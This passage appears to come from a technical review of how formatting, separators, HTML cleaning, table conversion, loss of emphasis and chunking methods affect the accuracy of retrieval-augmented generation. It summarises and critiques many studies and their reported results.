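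The rise from 24.0% to 99.5% for format is mostly a result of how the researchers chose the test pairs. They picked pairs on which this same model had flipped, so its starting score should have been close to zero. The higher starting scores suggest that some of the original flips happened by chance. The starting score for metadata, 94.0%, is so high that those pairs may have differed in some way from the ones that first failed.

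The trivia test is a better guide because its 100 pairs per change were a random sample. The retriever (Bing) and the web pages were also new to the trained model. DPO raised robustness by 1 to 7 points. SFT raised it by 1 to 5.5 points on four families and lowered it by 2 points on the fifth. The improvement is still worthwhile, since DPO cut the flip rate for format changes from 9.2% to 4.2%.

### Separators within and between items

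Changing the separator character inside identifiers can affect how well a small model looks them up. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reused the random-identifier lookup test from *Lost in the Middle*, in which identifiers normally contain hyphens, as in 550e8400-e29b. With 40 key-value pairs, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's average score across all positions of the requested pair fell from 0.810 with hyphens to 0.102 with ampersands.

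The ampersands were inside the identifiers, not between documents, so the model had to copy a different string as its answer as well as find it. The result therefore doesn't show that a new separator between two Wikipedia passages would do similar damage. The best format also differed between models. The LLaMA models did best with no punctuation, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with hyphens when the identifiers were short and with no punctuation when they were long.

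Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is tokenization, or how text is split into tokens. Some punctuation makes Qwen's tokenizer produce more tokens for the same identifiers, and accuracy was lower with that punctuation (correlation −0.82). Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-2 turns many of these symbols into one token each and its accuracy still varied. The second is that, in each model, the more successful format spread the last token's attention more evenly over the prompt instead of concentrating it at the two ends.

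Their remedy, Contextual Normalization, uses that second idea. It replaces the spaces in some of the sentences with a chosen character, so that "Polly Walker plays Jill Bigelow" might become "Polly-Walker-plays-Jill-Bigelow". To choose the character, it runs a few sample prompts and measures the average position of the last token's attention:

$$m = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)\,p_t, \qquad \text{ABS} = 1 - |2m - 1|.$$

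Here $p_t$ is the share of that attention that goes to token $t$ of $T$, so $m$ is 0 if the first token gets all of it and 1 if the last token does. The method selects the character with the highest average attention balance score (ABS). If half the attention goes to the first token and half to the last, $m$ is 0.5 and the score is a perfect 1, even though the tokens in between get no attention. The score can therefore detect a lean towards one end, but not the U shape that the method is supposed to correct.

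The method did help in a controlled test with one gold document among nine distractors, where LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy averaged over positions rose by nearly 30%. On LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.0 points, or about one to five questions, and most scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and were already old in 2025. These results give developers no reason to put hyphens between words for a current model.

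In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested separators on somewhat larger models. They placed worked examples before each exam question and tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator between examples. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more stable than the 8-billion-parameter one.

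GPT-4o had the widest gap between its best and worst results across the 30 separators, with 78.6% accuracy for "@" and 33.0% for "?". Its average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, which shows that such a gap can depend heavily on one separator. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more stable and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.2 points.

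These results concern worked examples, which show the model what kind of reply to give. If the boundaries between the examples are unclear, the model may misread the task. Retrieved documents supply facts instead, and a typical RAG prompt separates them with numbered headings and blank lines, so the effect is probably a different size for them.

### Why cleaned HTML helped and raw HTML hurt

HTML tags show which cells belong to the same table row and which heading a paragraph falls under, and plain text often loses both. *HtmlRAG* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed giving the language model HTML instead of plain text. The obstacle is length, because the retrieved web pages averaged more than 80,000 tokens, over 90% of which were style rules, scripts, comments and other material that visitors don't see.

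Their cleaning step deletes that material, shortens the tags and merges tags that only wrap other tags, leaving about 6% of the original length. A pruning step then groups the page into blocks, removes those least similar to the question, and uses a small language model to choose among the rest. Cleaning cuts 20 pages from 1.6 million tokens to 135,000, and pruning cuts them to about 4,000.

To compare formats without pruning, they gave Llama-3.1-70B up to 128,000 tokens of the same search results. The percentage of questions with a matching answer was:

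| Format | ASQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 44.0 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 81.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain text | 59.8 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 8.8 |
| Markdown | 56.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 92.0 | 8.3 |
| Cleaned HTML | 58.8 | 42.3 | 58.0 | 95.0 | 10.8 |

Raw HTML performed by far the worst, but at 80,000 tokens a page, the prompt had room for only one or two typical pages. The model never received most of the retrieved documents, so the result doesn't show that it read HTML badly.

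Cleaned HTML scored higher than plain text on three datasets and lower on two, always by 2 points or less, which is at most eight of the 400 questions in each dataset. The full method, with pruning, scored higher than the text-based methods on most measures, but those methods also selected their passages differently. The evidence shows that cleaned HTML can work about as well as plain text, but only weakly supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that HTML is better.

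Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PixelRAG*, got a far worse result with HTML. Their main proposal is to retrieve screenshots of web pages instead of text, and they tested HTML as an alternative. They cut Wikipedia's HTML into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, searched those chunks and gave the best three to Qwen3.5-4B. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | No documents | Plain text | Raw HTML | Right article found, text | Right article found, HTML |
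|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.4 | 55.9 | 26.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| NQ-Tables | 24.5 | 42.5 | 18.4 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| SimpleQA | 7.0 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 76.2 | 69.6 |

On Natural Questions, accuracy fell by 29.4 points, to below the model's score with no documents. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the reader model, because the search found the right article slightly more often than before. But the search could find the right article without finding the part that contains the answer. Tags count towards the 1,024 tokens in each chunk, so an HTML chunk holds less of the page's text. The HTML collection had 25.7 million chunks, compared with 15.7 million for plain text. Three HTML chunks may often have missed the sentence with the answer, and an instruction to use only the evidence would then have discouraged the model from answering from memory.

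Another of their experiments tested how HTML affects reading alone, without changing the search. The retriever picked the same plain-text chunks as before, but software replaced them with the matching parts of the original HTML before passing them to the reader. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 59.0% to 56.6% on questions about news articles. However, the reader listed for this test is Qwen3-VL-4B, a slightly older model that scored 69.0% on SimpleQA with plain text. If that model produced the HTML score, the drop on SimpleQA is 9.2 points instead of 11.8.

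Either way, this looks like a failure of the model. The HTML averaged about 29,000 characters, well within the model's limit of 65,000 tokens, so the tags did not push much text out. They made the passage 3.8 times as long and the fact harder to find.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues removed most of the tags' attributes and redundant layers, while Wang and colleagues removed scripts, style rules and navigation boxes but do not list attributes among what they removed. One study's reader model also had 70 billion parameters, while the other's had about 4 billion. Testing both models on the same cleaned and uncleaned pages would show which difference matters more.

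### Tables and lists

One drawback of plain text is that accuracy can depend on the program that extracts it. Wang and colleagues compared two such programs on Wikipedia pages. The reader model answered 71.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly with text from one program and 60.7% with text from the other. Some of this gap came from retrieval, which also searches the extracted text.

One example concerns the Morgan Prize, an award for student mathematicians. The question asked who received an honourable mention in 1996. On the web page, each year is a heading with the winner and the honourable mention below it. Text extraction turned the headings and the entries below them into consecutive lines of the same kind. The reader picked Kiran Kedlaya, who had received the mention in 1995, instead of Lenhard Ng. The prompt contained Ng's name without the layout that linked it to 1996. The reader answered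 correctly when given a screenshot of the list.

Converting a PDF can also damage a table before anyone chooses a format for it. Many conversion programs work page by page, and Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *MinerU-Popo* that this can split a table at a page break. The second half then has no column headings.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared Markdown, HTML and LaTeX on questions about tables in PDFs. When the model received the right page, Markdown gave the worst results, because it can't show a cell that spans several rows or columns. For example, if one cell in a cast table gives the series number for six actors, a Markdown version has to repeat the number or leave five cells blank, and the blanks can make it unclear which series those actors belong to.

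HTML was the worst of the three formats for retrieval. It also did comparatively badly over the whole pipeline, where the best combination of retriever and reader model used Markdown. If the retriever and reader model work best with different formats, a developer could search one version of a table and give the reader model another.

The same study compared formatting noise with recognition errors, such as misread characters in a scanned page. Severe recognition errors cut the performance of most retrievers and readers by nearly half. Inconsistent formatting barely changed scores on questions about ordinary text, but on tables, formulas and charts it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by up to 9.1% and Qwen2-72B's by about 7%.

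### Format comparisons on recent models

Tests from 2026 find modest average differences between formats for strong models. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) compared YAML, Markdown, JSON and TOON, a compact notation meant to save tokens, on 11 models that looked up data descriptions in files. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON, and the differences were not significant.

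Individual models varied more:

| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60% | 72% | 59% | 61% |

In the study, spreads were 1.6 to 5.4 points for frontier models and 9.8 to 20.1 for open-weight models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from a frontier laboratory, had a spread of 12.2, so size or general ability may matter more than whether the weights are public. Some of each spread is also due to chance.

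*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML tables with Markdown tables for 11 agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that searched a large collection of US Treasury Bulletins. HTML gave more correct answers for seven of them, but a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time if the formats were equally good. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown, so an average advantage for HTML would be a poor reason to choose it for them. The agents also worked in many steps, with GPT-5.4 making about 105 tool calls per question, so the format could affect what they found as well as how they read it.

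Converting a PDF to Markdown can change its content as well as its format. In *CLEAR* (2026), models answered questions about the figures in a scientific paper from either the original PDF or a Markdown version. Models scored higher with Markdown in four of six matched comparisons, once by 12.3 points. But the conversion software had also added descriptions of the figures, which sometimes correctly stated a value that a model misjudged from the plot, so at least part of the advantage came from the added text. Two of the descriptions were wrong and caused the only errors specific to the Markdown version.

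### When converters remove emphasis

People who write business documents often mark an important rule in red or highlight it. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), Zhao, Pandey and Misra tested what happens when a converter discards those marks. They gave models 76 real policy documents and asked for every requirement that the author had singled out for attention. The answer key was the requirements in red or highlighted text in the Word files.

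They scored the lists with F1, which is high only when a list includes most of the marked requirements and few others. With their own converter, which keeps the marks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.690. With docx2python, which keeps character formatting, it scored 0.586. With Docling, a widely used converter that drops colour and highlighting, it scored 0.150, and with plain text it scored 0.075. None of the six models tested, five from Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, scored above 0.075 with plain text.

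Information was clearly lost here, because the wording gives only a weak hint of which requirements the author marked. No reader could do the task well from the words alone, but a model could still have replied that it could not tell. Given Docling's text, Claude Opus 4.6 instead guessed and wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, compared with 1.1% when the marks were present. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, listed very few requirements.

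Zhao and colleagues also removed one kind of formatting at a time. F1 fell by 0.302 without highlighting and by 0.262 without colour. Removing bold, italics or strikethrough made almost no difference. They suggest that bold is too common to signal anything. A simpler explanation is that the answer key included only red and highlighted text, so bold could hardly have mattered. Bold might matter more in another task, such as finding defined terms.

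Telling the model what the marks meant, with labels such as "critical warning", helped a little more than showing the colour code alone. In a preregistered test, the labels raised the score by a further 0.085 (interval 0.035 to 0.145). These labels add an interpretation that the document's author never wrote. They worked here because red usually did mean "important", but they could mislead a model reading documents from a company that uses red for deleted text.

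The problem is common enough to matter. Of about 6,460 policy documents, 32.8% contained red text or highlighting, and 10.3% used it on a sentence that stated an obligation.

### Software between the file and the model

When people upload a file to a commercial system, the company decides how to convert it before the model reads it. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) gave document systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba the same content in different file formats. Accuracy dropped by up to 56%, and the worst format differed between systems. When a format changed which parts of the document a system relied on, accuracy tended to fall (correlation −0.47). Because the tests measured whole systems, including each company's file conversion, they cannot show how much the model contributed to these drops.

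*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found an effect of file format that the model probably did not cause. It put five codes in a web file and asked AI search services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. OpenAI's service returned all five from HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF files. It also downloaded the Markdown, XML, CSV and Word versions, but reported that it did not support them.

The researchers then took one file and changed only the label that a web server sends to describe its type. OpenAI's service read the file when it was labeled HTML or plain text, but rejected it when it was labeled Markdown, XML or CSV. The other two services could use the file under the three labels that OpenAI's service rejected. A website that offers Markdown pages to help AI models could therefore be left out of some answers.

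### Which effects are failures of the model

The check from the start of the section, whether software could restore the original, separates most of these results:

| Change | Information | Main cause of worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| JSON or HTML around the same passage | Kept | The reader |
| Ampersands for hyphens in identifiers | Kept, but the answer string changes | The reader |
| The matching HTML in place of a text chunk | Kept, with many extra tags | The reader |
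| Raw web pages in a limited prompt | Partly pushed out | Lack of space |
| Merged cells in Markdown, flattened lists | Partly lost | The converter |
| Colour and highlighting removed | Lost | The converter |
| Unsupported file type | Never reaches the model | The service's software |

Dates, web addresses and descriptions of figures do not belong in this table because they add information. A model that changes its answer after seeing a later date may be right to do so. In SURE, the dates were invented and the questions rarely depended on time, so changing an answer because of them counts as a failure, though a small one.

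The clear failures all come from small or older models. In the one study that tested several formats side by side, switching between formats that keep the information changed the accuracy of the strongest recent models by about 5 points or less. But that study compared averages, and SURE's results for simplified English show that many individual answers can change while the average stays steady. None of the 2026 format tests reports how often a current large model changes its answer when the same retrieved passage is switched from plain text to JSON, beyond how often it changes when the identical prompt is repeated.

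## Comparisons of ways to cut documents into chunks

Chunking experiments are harder to interpret than experiments on order or markup, because the retriever searches the same chunks that later appear in the prompt. Moving a chunk boundary can change both which text the system finds and how that text is presented to the model.

Most studies compare some version of these four methods:

- Fixed-size chunking starts a new chunk after a set number of tokens, words or characters, even in the middle of a sentence.
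- Sentence chunking fills each chunk with whole sentences.
- Semantic chunking compares the meaning of neighbouring sentences, usually with embedding vectors, and cuts where the similarity drops.
- Structure-based chunking cuts at boundaries the author made, such as headings, paragraphs, pages or the functions in a program.

Recursive chunking splits a document at paragraph breaks where it can, and at sentence or character boundaries only when a piece is still too long.

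Overlap repeats the end of one chunk at the start of the next. If a share $r$ of each chunk is repeated text, the number of chunks grows by a factor of $1/(1-r)$, so a 20% overlap means 25% more chunks to store and search.

### A cut between a fact and its subject

Suppose an article about a cinema contains the sentences "The Regal opened on Station Road in 1931. It closed in 1987." Fixed-size chunking puts them in separate chunks, and a user asks when the Regal closed.

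The chunk with the closing date doesn't contain the cinema's name, so the retriever may rank it low and return only the chunk about the opening. The reader then can't find the answer. If the retriever returns both chunks, a page about another cinema, the Odeon, may end up between them. The prompt then contains all the evidence, but "It closed in 1987" seems to refer to the Odeon. If the two chunks stay together in their original order, the cut probably does no harm.

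An overlap of one sentence would keep the name and the date together. Adding the article's title to each chunk would also help.

*Adaptive Chunking* (de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero, 2026) measured how many pronouns ended up in a different chunk from the name they referred to. In 33 legal, technical and social science documents, chunks of five sentences separated an average of 13.7% of these pairs, while a recursive method with a limit of 1,100 tokens separated 1.0%. Much of the difference comes from size, since the recursive chunks were about six times as long and the documents therefore needed far fewer cuts.

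### Why the final score mixes two effects

Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the complete evidence reaches the reader, $a$ the reader's accuracy on those questions, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is

$$A = ra + (1-r)b.$$

If the reader scores 80% with the evidence and 20% without it, increasing $r$ from 70% to 80% raises overall accuracy from 62% to 68%. The new chunking method appears to have improved the reader's answers by 6 percentage points, even though the reader is equally good at using the text in both cases.

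Comparing $a$ between two methods doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two methods may deliver the evidence for different questions. A method that delivers the evidence for harder questions could have a lower $a$ for that reason alone.

Retrieval scores can be misleading too. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared a recursive semantic method with fixed-size chunks on questions about books. The semantic method found 67.6% of the relevant chunks in its top ten results, while fixed-size chunking found 39.7%. But the share of questions with at least one relevant chunk in the top five differed much less, at 92.4% and 87.9%. The average answer scores were 3.65 and 3.30 out of 5, respectively.

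The large gap in the first measure arises partly because the methods produce different numbers of relevant chunks. If a method cuts the relevant text into 20 chunks, ten results can include at most half of them.

In *Breaking It Down* (Allamraju, Chitale and colleagues, 2025), retrieval scores and answer scores ranked two chunking methods in opposite orders. With one embedding model, fixed-size chunks scored about zero for retrieval on biomedical articles, while a trained semantic method put a relevant chunk in the top five for some questions. Yet the answers from fixed-size chunks shared more wording with the reference answers (22.3 against 19.5 on a 100-point scale). Either the language model answered from what it had learned in training, or the retrieval score missed relevant text in the fixed-size chunks.

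### Size, overlap and context length on Wikipedia questions

In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (January 2026), Bennani and Moslonka varied the chunking method, chunk size, overlap and total context length on Natural Questions, the set of Google questions used in many of the order experiments. Their chunks ranged from 50 to 500 tokens, with either no overlap or 20% overlap. The reader, Ministral-8B, had to answer from the retrieved text or output "NONE".

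The system added chunks in rank order until the prompt reached a limit of 500 to 10,000 tokens. This is fairer than always retrieving five chunks, which would give more text to methods with longer chunks.

Overlap made almost no difference. It changed the share of exactly matching answers by at most 0.1 points, and BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer's meaning is to the reference, by at most 0.004 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Two opposing effects may have cancelled out, though. Overlap can keep a fact in the same chunk as its subject, but under the token limit, the repeated text takes up space that another chunk could have used.

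Sentence and semantic chunking performed about equally well up to 5,000 tokens, and both did better than fixed-size chunking. With sentence chunks of 300 tokens, BERTScore was stable up to about 2,500 tokens, then fell 4–5% by 10,000. The share of "NONE" replies also fell, from about 30% at 500 tokens to 11% at 10,000, so the model attempted more questions.

The decline in quality has more to do with the amount of retrieved text than with how it was cut. Bennani and Moslonka also warn that the point at which quality falls depends on the model. Ministral-8B dates from 2024, so its 2,500-token point is a poor guide for a current system.

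### Code completion

Programs have clear internal boundaries, so structure-based chunking might work especially well on them. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues tested this in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (May 2026) by having models fill in missing code with the help of code retrieved from the project's other files. They combined four chunking methods, four retrievers, five models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, nine settings for chunk size and context length, and two benchmarks. Not every model ran on both benchmarks, so there were 864 combinations in total.

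On RepoEval, the main benchmark, the average percentage of exact matches was:

| Method | What the chunks contain | Calls to code in other files | Single lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 34.1 | 43.8 |
| Function | Whole functions, but no code outside them | 42.3 | 51.3 |
| Declaration | Class outlines and function headers, without the code inside methods | 45.9 | 54.8 |
| cAST | The whole file, cut along its syntax | 45.9 | 56.5 |
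| Sliding window | The whole file, in overlapping fixed-size pieces | 46.2 | 56.9 |

With each retriever, the scores of the best and worst chunking methods differed by 3.4 to 6.5 points. Switching retrievers while keeping the same chunking method changed the score by at most 1.1 points.

The chunking methods index different text, which may explain why chunking appears several times as important as retrieval here. The sliding window and cAST both keep the whole file and differ mainly in where they cut it, and their scores were within 0.4 points of each other. The larger gap between these two methods and function chunking probably comes mostly from the code that function chunking leaves out. Function chunks were also short, so ten of them often didn't fill the longest context, but the gap remained with shorter contexts that they could fill.

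Adding retrieved code raised scores by 7 to 13 points, so retrieval mattered even though the choice of retriever made little difference. The four retrievers may have found equally useful code, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how relevant the retrieved chunks were.

In their results, the effect of chunk size also depended on context length. With 2,048 tokens of retrieved code, larger chunks lowered the score by up to 1.9 points because fewer of them fitted. With 8,192 tokens, larger chunks no longer lowered the score. Overlap between chunks changed scores by less than 0.5 points for the two larger chunk sizes. For the smallest, a 25-line overlap lowered the score by 1.2 points on one task, possibly because the repeated text left less room for new code.

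### Choosing a method for each document

Adaptive Chunking, the system from the study of separated pronouns, picks a chunking method for each document. It tries four methods and scores the resulting chunks on five measures, including how many pronouns stay in the same chunk as the names they refer to and how many tables and paragraphs stay whole. It then uses the method with the highest average score.

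De Moura Júnior and colleagues compared Adaptive Chunking with one-page chunks and a widely used recursive splitter on 99 questions, three per document. The reader, GPT-4.1, received ten chunks and could reply that it didn't know. It answered 65 questions with Adaptive Chunking and 49 with each of the other two methods.

A question counts as "answered" if the model did not decline it. The model's answers scored 78.0% for correctness with Adaptive Chunking, 73.3% with page chunks and 70.1% with the recursive splitter. If declined questions count as zero, the averages over all 99 questions are about 51%, 36% and 35%, so the extra answers were not just bad guesses.

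The difference of 16 questions is uncertain. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 30 percentage points. The real interval may be narrower because both methods were tested on the same questions. The study doesn't publish how many questions changed in each direction, but if 28 went from declined to answered and 12 went the other way, the interval would be about 4 to 28 points. However, one badly cut document could affect all three of its questions, which would make the interval wider.

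Better retrieval explains at least part of the gain. A judge model rated the retrieved evidence 67.7% complete with Adaptive Chunking, compared with 59.1% for page chunks and 58.1% for the recursive splitter.

The experiment also can't show whether choosing a method for each document helped, because all four of Adaptive Chunking's candidate methods merged tiny chunks and split oversized ones, and the two methods it was compared with did not. Using just one of the four candidates for every document averaged 90.7% on the five measures, close to Adaptive Chunking's 91.1%, but De Moura Júnior and colleagues did not test that candidate on the questions.

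### Better retrieval with worse answers

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports 56 runs on the same 500 questions. In 32 of them, the system retrieved between two and five chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, without added noise. The average results in percent were:

| Chunks retrieved | Found the right paragraph | Answer text in the prompt | Exact match |
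|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 40.8 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 36.7 |

Retrieval improved at every step, but answers improved only up to three chunks and then became much worse. The paper suggests that the extra text distracted the model or that the prompts were too long.

The second explanation seems likely. The answers came from FLAN-T5-base, a small older model, and the software cut off every prompt at 512 tokens. Prompts with five chunks averaged 470 tokens, so many must have approached or exceeded the limit. The question came after the documents, so cutting off the end of a prompt would have removed part or all of the question.

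The results also varied too erratically between settings for distraction to fully explain them. Five chunks of 120 tokens gave 19.6% exact matches, while five chunks of 140 tokens gave 45.4%. These results are therefore weak evidence about how larger reader models handle extra chunks.

The runs show that chunking can destroy evidence before any search takes place. Some answers were lost because the pipeline discarded very short chunks, and others were split between two chunks. These losses made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable with 80-token chunks, compared with 3 with 140-token chunks.

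### The same text with different boundaries

Research on citations comes closest to testing how chunking affects the model that reads the documents, separately from search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four models complete documents, without any search, and asked them to answer questions and cite numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models saw the same sentences in the same order at every chunk size, so only the boundaries and labels changed.

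Citations were worst with chunks of one or two sentences and usually best with chunks of four to eight. Compared with the smallest chunks, the best size improved citation quality by a median of 40% but changed the correctness of the answers by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

Moving chunk boundaries alone therefore seems to have little effect on average accuracy. But this test kept neighbouring chunks together, so a model could always read "It closed in 1987" straight after the sentence about the Regal. The results are also only averages, so they don't show how many individual answers flipped. In SURE, shuffling the sentences within a single passage flipped some answers, even though the wording stayed the same.

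In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt's total length constant. They started with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs per question, two to four of which contained the evidence. They then removed distractors in stages and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same articles. The evidence stayed in about the same part of the prompt.

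Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 generally scored 5–10% higher with fewer documents, while Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents. Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long prompt.

But the design also changes the distractors. The paragraphs that Levy and colleagues removed came from a search for the question, so they were likely to be misleading, while the replacement text was just whatever sat next to a retrieved paragraph. When they used random paragraphs as distractors instead, the larger models did better with more documents. Both experiments increased the number of boundaries but had opposite results, so the content of the distractors probably mattered more than the boundaries.

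### Restoring titles and neighbouring text

In parent-child chunking, a system searches small chunks but shows the reader the larger section that each one came from. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) describes a system that searches chunks of about 320 tokens and shows sections of up to 3,500 tokens. For the cinema question, the search could match a single sentence, and the reader would receive the whole history of the building.

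Expanding a chunk to its full section may also bring in misleading text. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) therefore recommends doing so when an answer needs continuous context, but not when the model reading the text is easily distracted.

*Tessera* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence such methods could recover, using the Wikipedia pages and the small reader model, Qwen3.5-4B, from the *PixelRAG* experiments. For 5,883 questions, a grader model quoted the evidence on the source page, and software searched for those quotations at each stage of the pipeline. The top ten chunks included one from the right page for 92.7% of the questions, but the three chunks given to the reader model contained the quoted evidence for only 59.5%.

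In 715 cases, a single stored chunk held all the evidence but didn't reach the reader model. Putting that chunk in place of the third one in the prompt raised accuracy from 49.1% to 78.5%, as 226 answers became correct and 16 became wrong. Using a different chunk from the same page changed accuracy by only 2.1 points. The model could use the evidence well when given it, so most of these errors came from search and ranking.

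Some evidence also lost its context. Of the table cells that survived word for word in a chunk, 31% were separated from the table's main column headers. A reader might see "2004" without knowing whether a politician took office or left that year.

Hua and colleagues' system, Tessera, goes back to the retrieved pages and splits them into paragraphs, list items and table rows. It adds the page title, section headings and column headers to each piece, then replaces the third chunk with the pieces most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points with the same index, retriever, reader and token limit.

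This gain comes from both better labels and a better choice of text, since Tessera can include rows that the original chunks had lost. Hua and colleagues also tried simpler fixes, such as adding neighbouring chunks or putting structural labels in front of the existing chunks. None added more than 2.2 points, so the choice of text probably accounts for much of Tessera's advantage.

Adding context before the search makes the two effects harder to separate. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, added page titles, headings and neighbouring text to the chunks of a company wiki before indexing them. On 600 questions, the results on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

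| Added context | Top result from the right page | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.388 |
| Page title | 0.483 | 0.477 |
| Text after the chunk | 0.460 | 0.404 |
| Title, heading and text on both sides | 0.528 | 0.529 |

Retrieval improved along with the answers, so the gain of 0.141 in the answer score can't all be credited to the reader. Adding the title improved retrieval about as much as adding the following text did, but it improved the answers far more. The title may have helped the reader understand the chunks as well as helping the search find them. Adding the titles only after retrieval would test this.

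### Why studies disagree on the best size

The recommended sizes come from quite different tests:

| Study | Sizes tested | Text given to the reader | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennani and Moslonka | 50–500 tokens | 500–10,000 tokens | 150–300 tokens |
| Wu and colleagues (code) | 1,000–3,000 characters, not counting spaces | Up to ten chunks and 2,048–8,192 tokens | 2,000 characters |
| *A Systems-Level Analysis* | 80–140 tokens | Two to five chunks, about 450 tokens at most | 120 tokens |

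The third study did not compare 120-token chunks with 1,000-token chunks, so it cannot show which is better. Hua and colleagues compared 512-token chunks with 1,024-token chunks and found that fewer questions were answered with the smaller ones.

The retriever matters too. A dense retriever's vector for a chunk is roughly the average of the vectors for its $n$ sentences:

$$e(c) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(s_i).$$

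One relevant sentence makes up half of this average in a two-sentence chunk but only a thirtieth in a thirty-sentence chunk, so the search may miss it in the longer chunk. But if chunks are too small, the answer may be spread over several of them, none of which matches the question well. The best size therefore depends on whether the answer takes up one sentence or several paragraphs.

Some of the disagreement may also be noise. *Enhancing Retrieval Augmented Generation with Hierarchical Text Segmentation Chunking* (2025) favours 1,024-token chunks for questions about stories, but they scored only 0.15 points higher than 2,048-token chunks (26.54 compared with 26.39).

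### A clean test of the reader

A test of the reader alone would skip the search and use saved passages that contain all the evidence. The wording, the distractors, the position of the evidence and the total length would stay the same, and each prompt would run more than once. For the cinema question, the prompts could differ as follows:

1. Both sentences are in one chunk.
2. A chunk boundary separates them, but they stay next to each other.
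3. The page about the Odeon comes between them.
4. The Odeon page is still between them, but both chunks carry the title "The Regal".

Comparing prompts 1 and 2 would measure the effect of the boundary. Comparing prompts 2 and 3 would show how much the separation matters, and comparing prompts 3 and 4 would show how much of the resulting loss a title recovers. The other prompts would need labels as long as the title so that the fourth isn't longer. Each comparison should report the number of answer flips as well as average accuracy.

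In a working system, researchers could combine two ways of cutting documents for the search with two ways of cutting them for the language model that reads the results. If the search ranks the same small chunks each time, a difference in answers between showing the model those chunks and showing it larger ones can't come from the ranking. It could still come from the added length, so a further comparison would need to pad the small chunks with unrelated text until they are as long as the larger ones.

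*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the rank of the evidence, the number of tokens returned and the amount of duplicated text alongside the final result. It also recommends counting a chunk as relevant only if it contains the evidence the task needs. A chunk that says "It closed in 1987" would therefore count only if it also showed that "it" was the Regal.

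## Remedies that change the prompt or the attention computation

Developers can try to make answers more stable without retraining the model. Some remedies change only the prompt. Others use or change the model's attention, so they need access to its internals. A few of these prevent document order from affecting the answer, apart from rounding error, but most of those also stop the model from using one document to interpret another.

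### Putting the best documents in the best places

The simplest remedy is to put the highest-ranked documents where the model uses them best. If that is at both ends of the prompt, a developer could arrange five documents in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, so that the best match comes first and the second-best comes last. *Attention Basin* (2026) introduces AttnRank, which uses a small set of sample prompts to find the positions that receive the most attention from each model, then puts the most relevant documents there. The paper reports substantial improvements for ten models on multi-hop questions and on tasks with worked examples.

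These methods depend on knowing which documents are relevant. MaxRelevance, which followed the same principle, did no better than shuffling the documents when tested on real search results, where hard distractors also rank highly.

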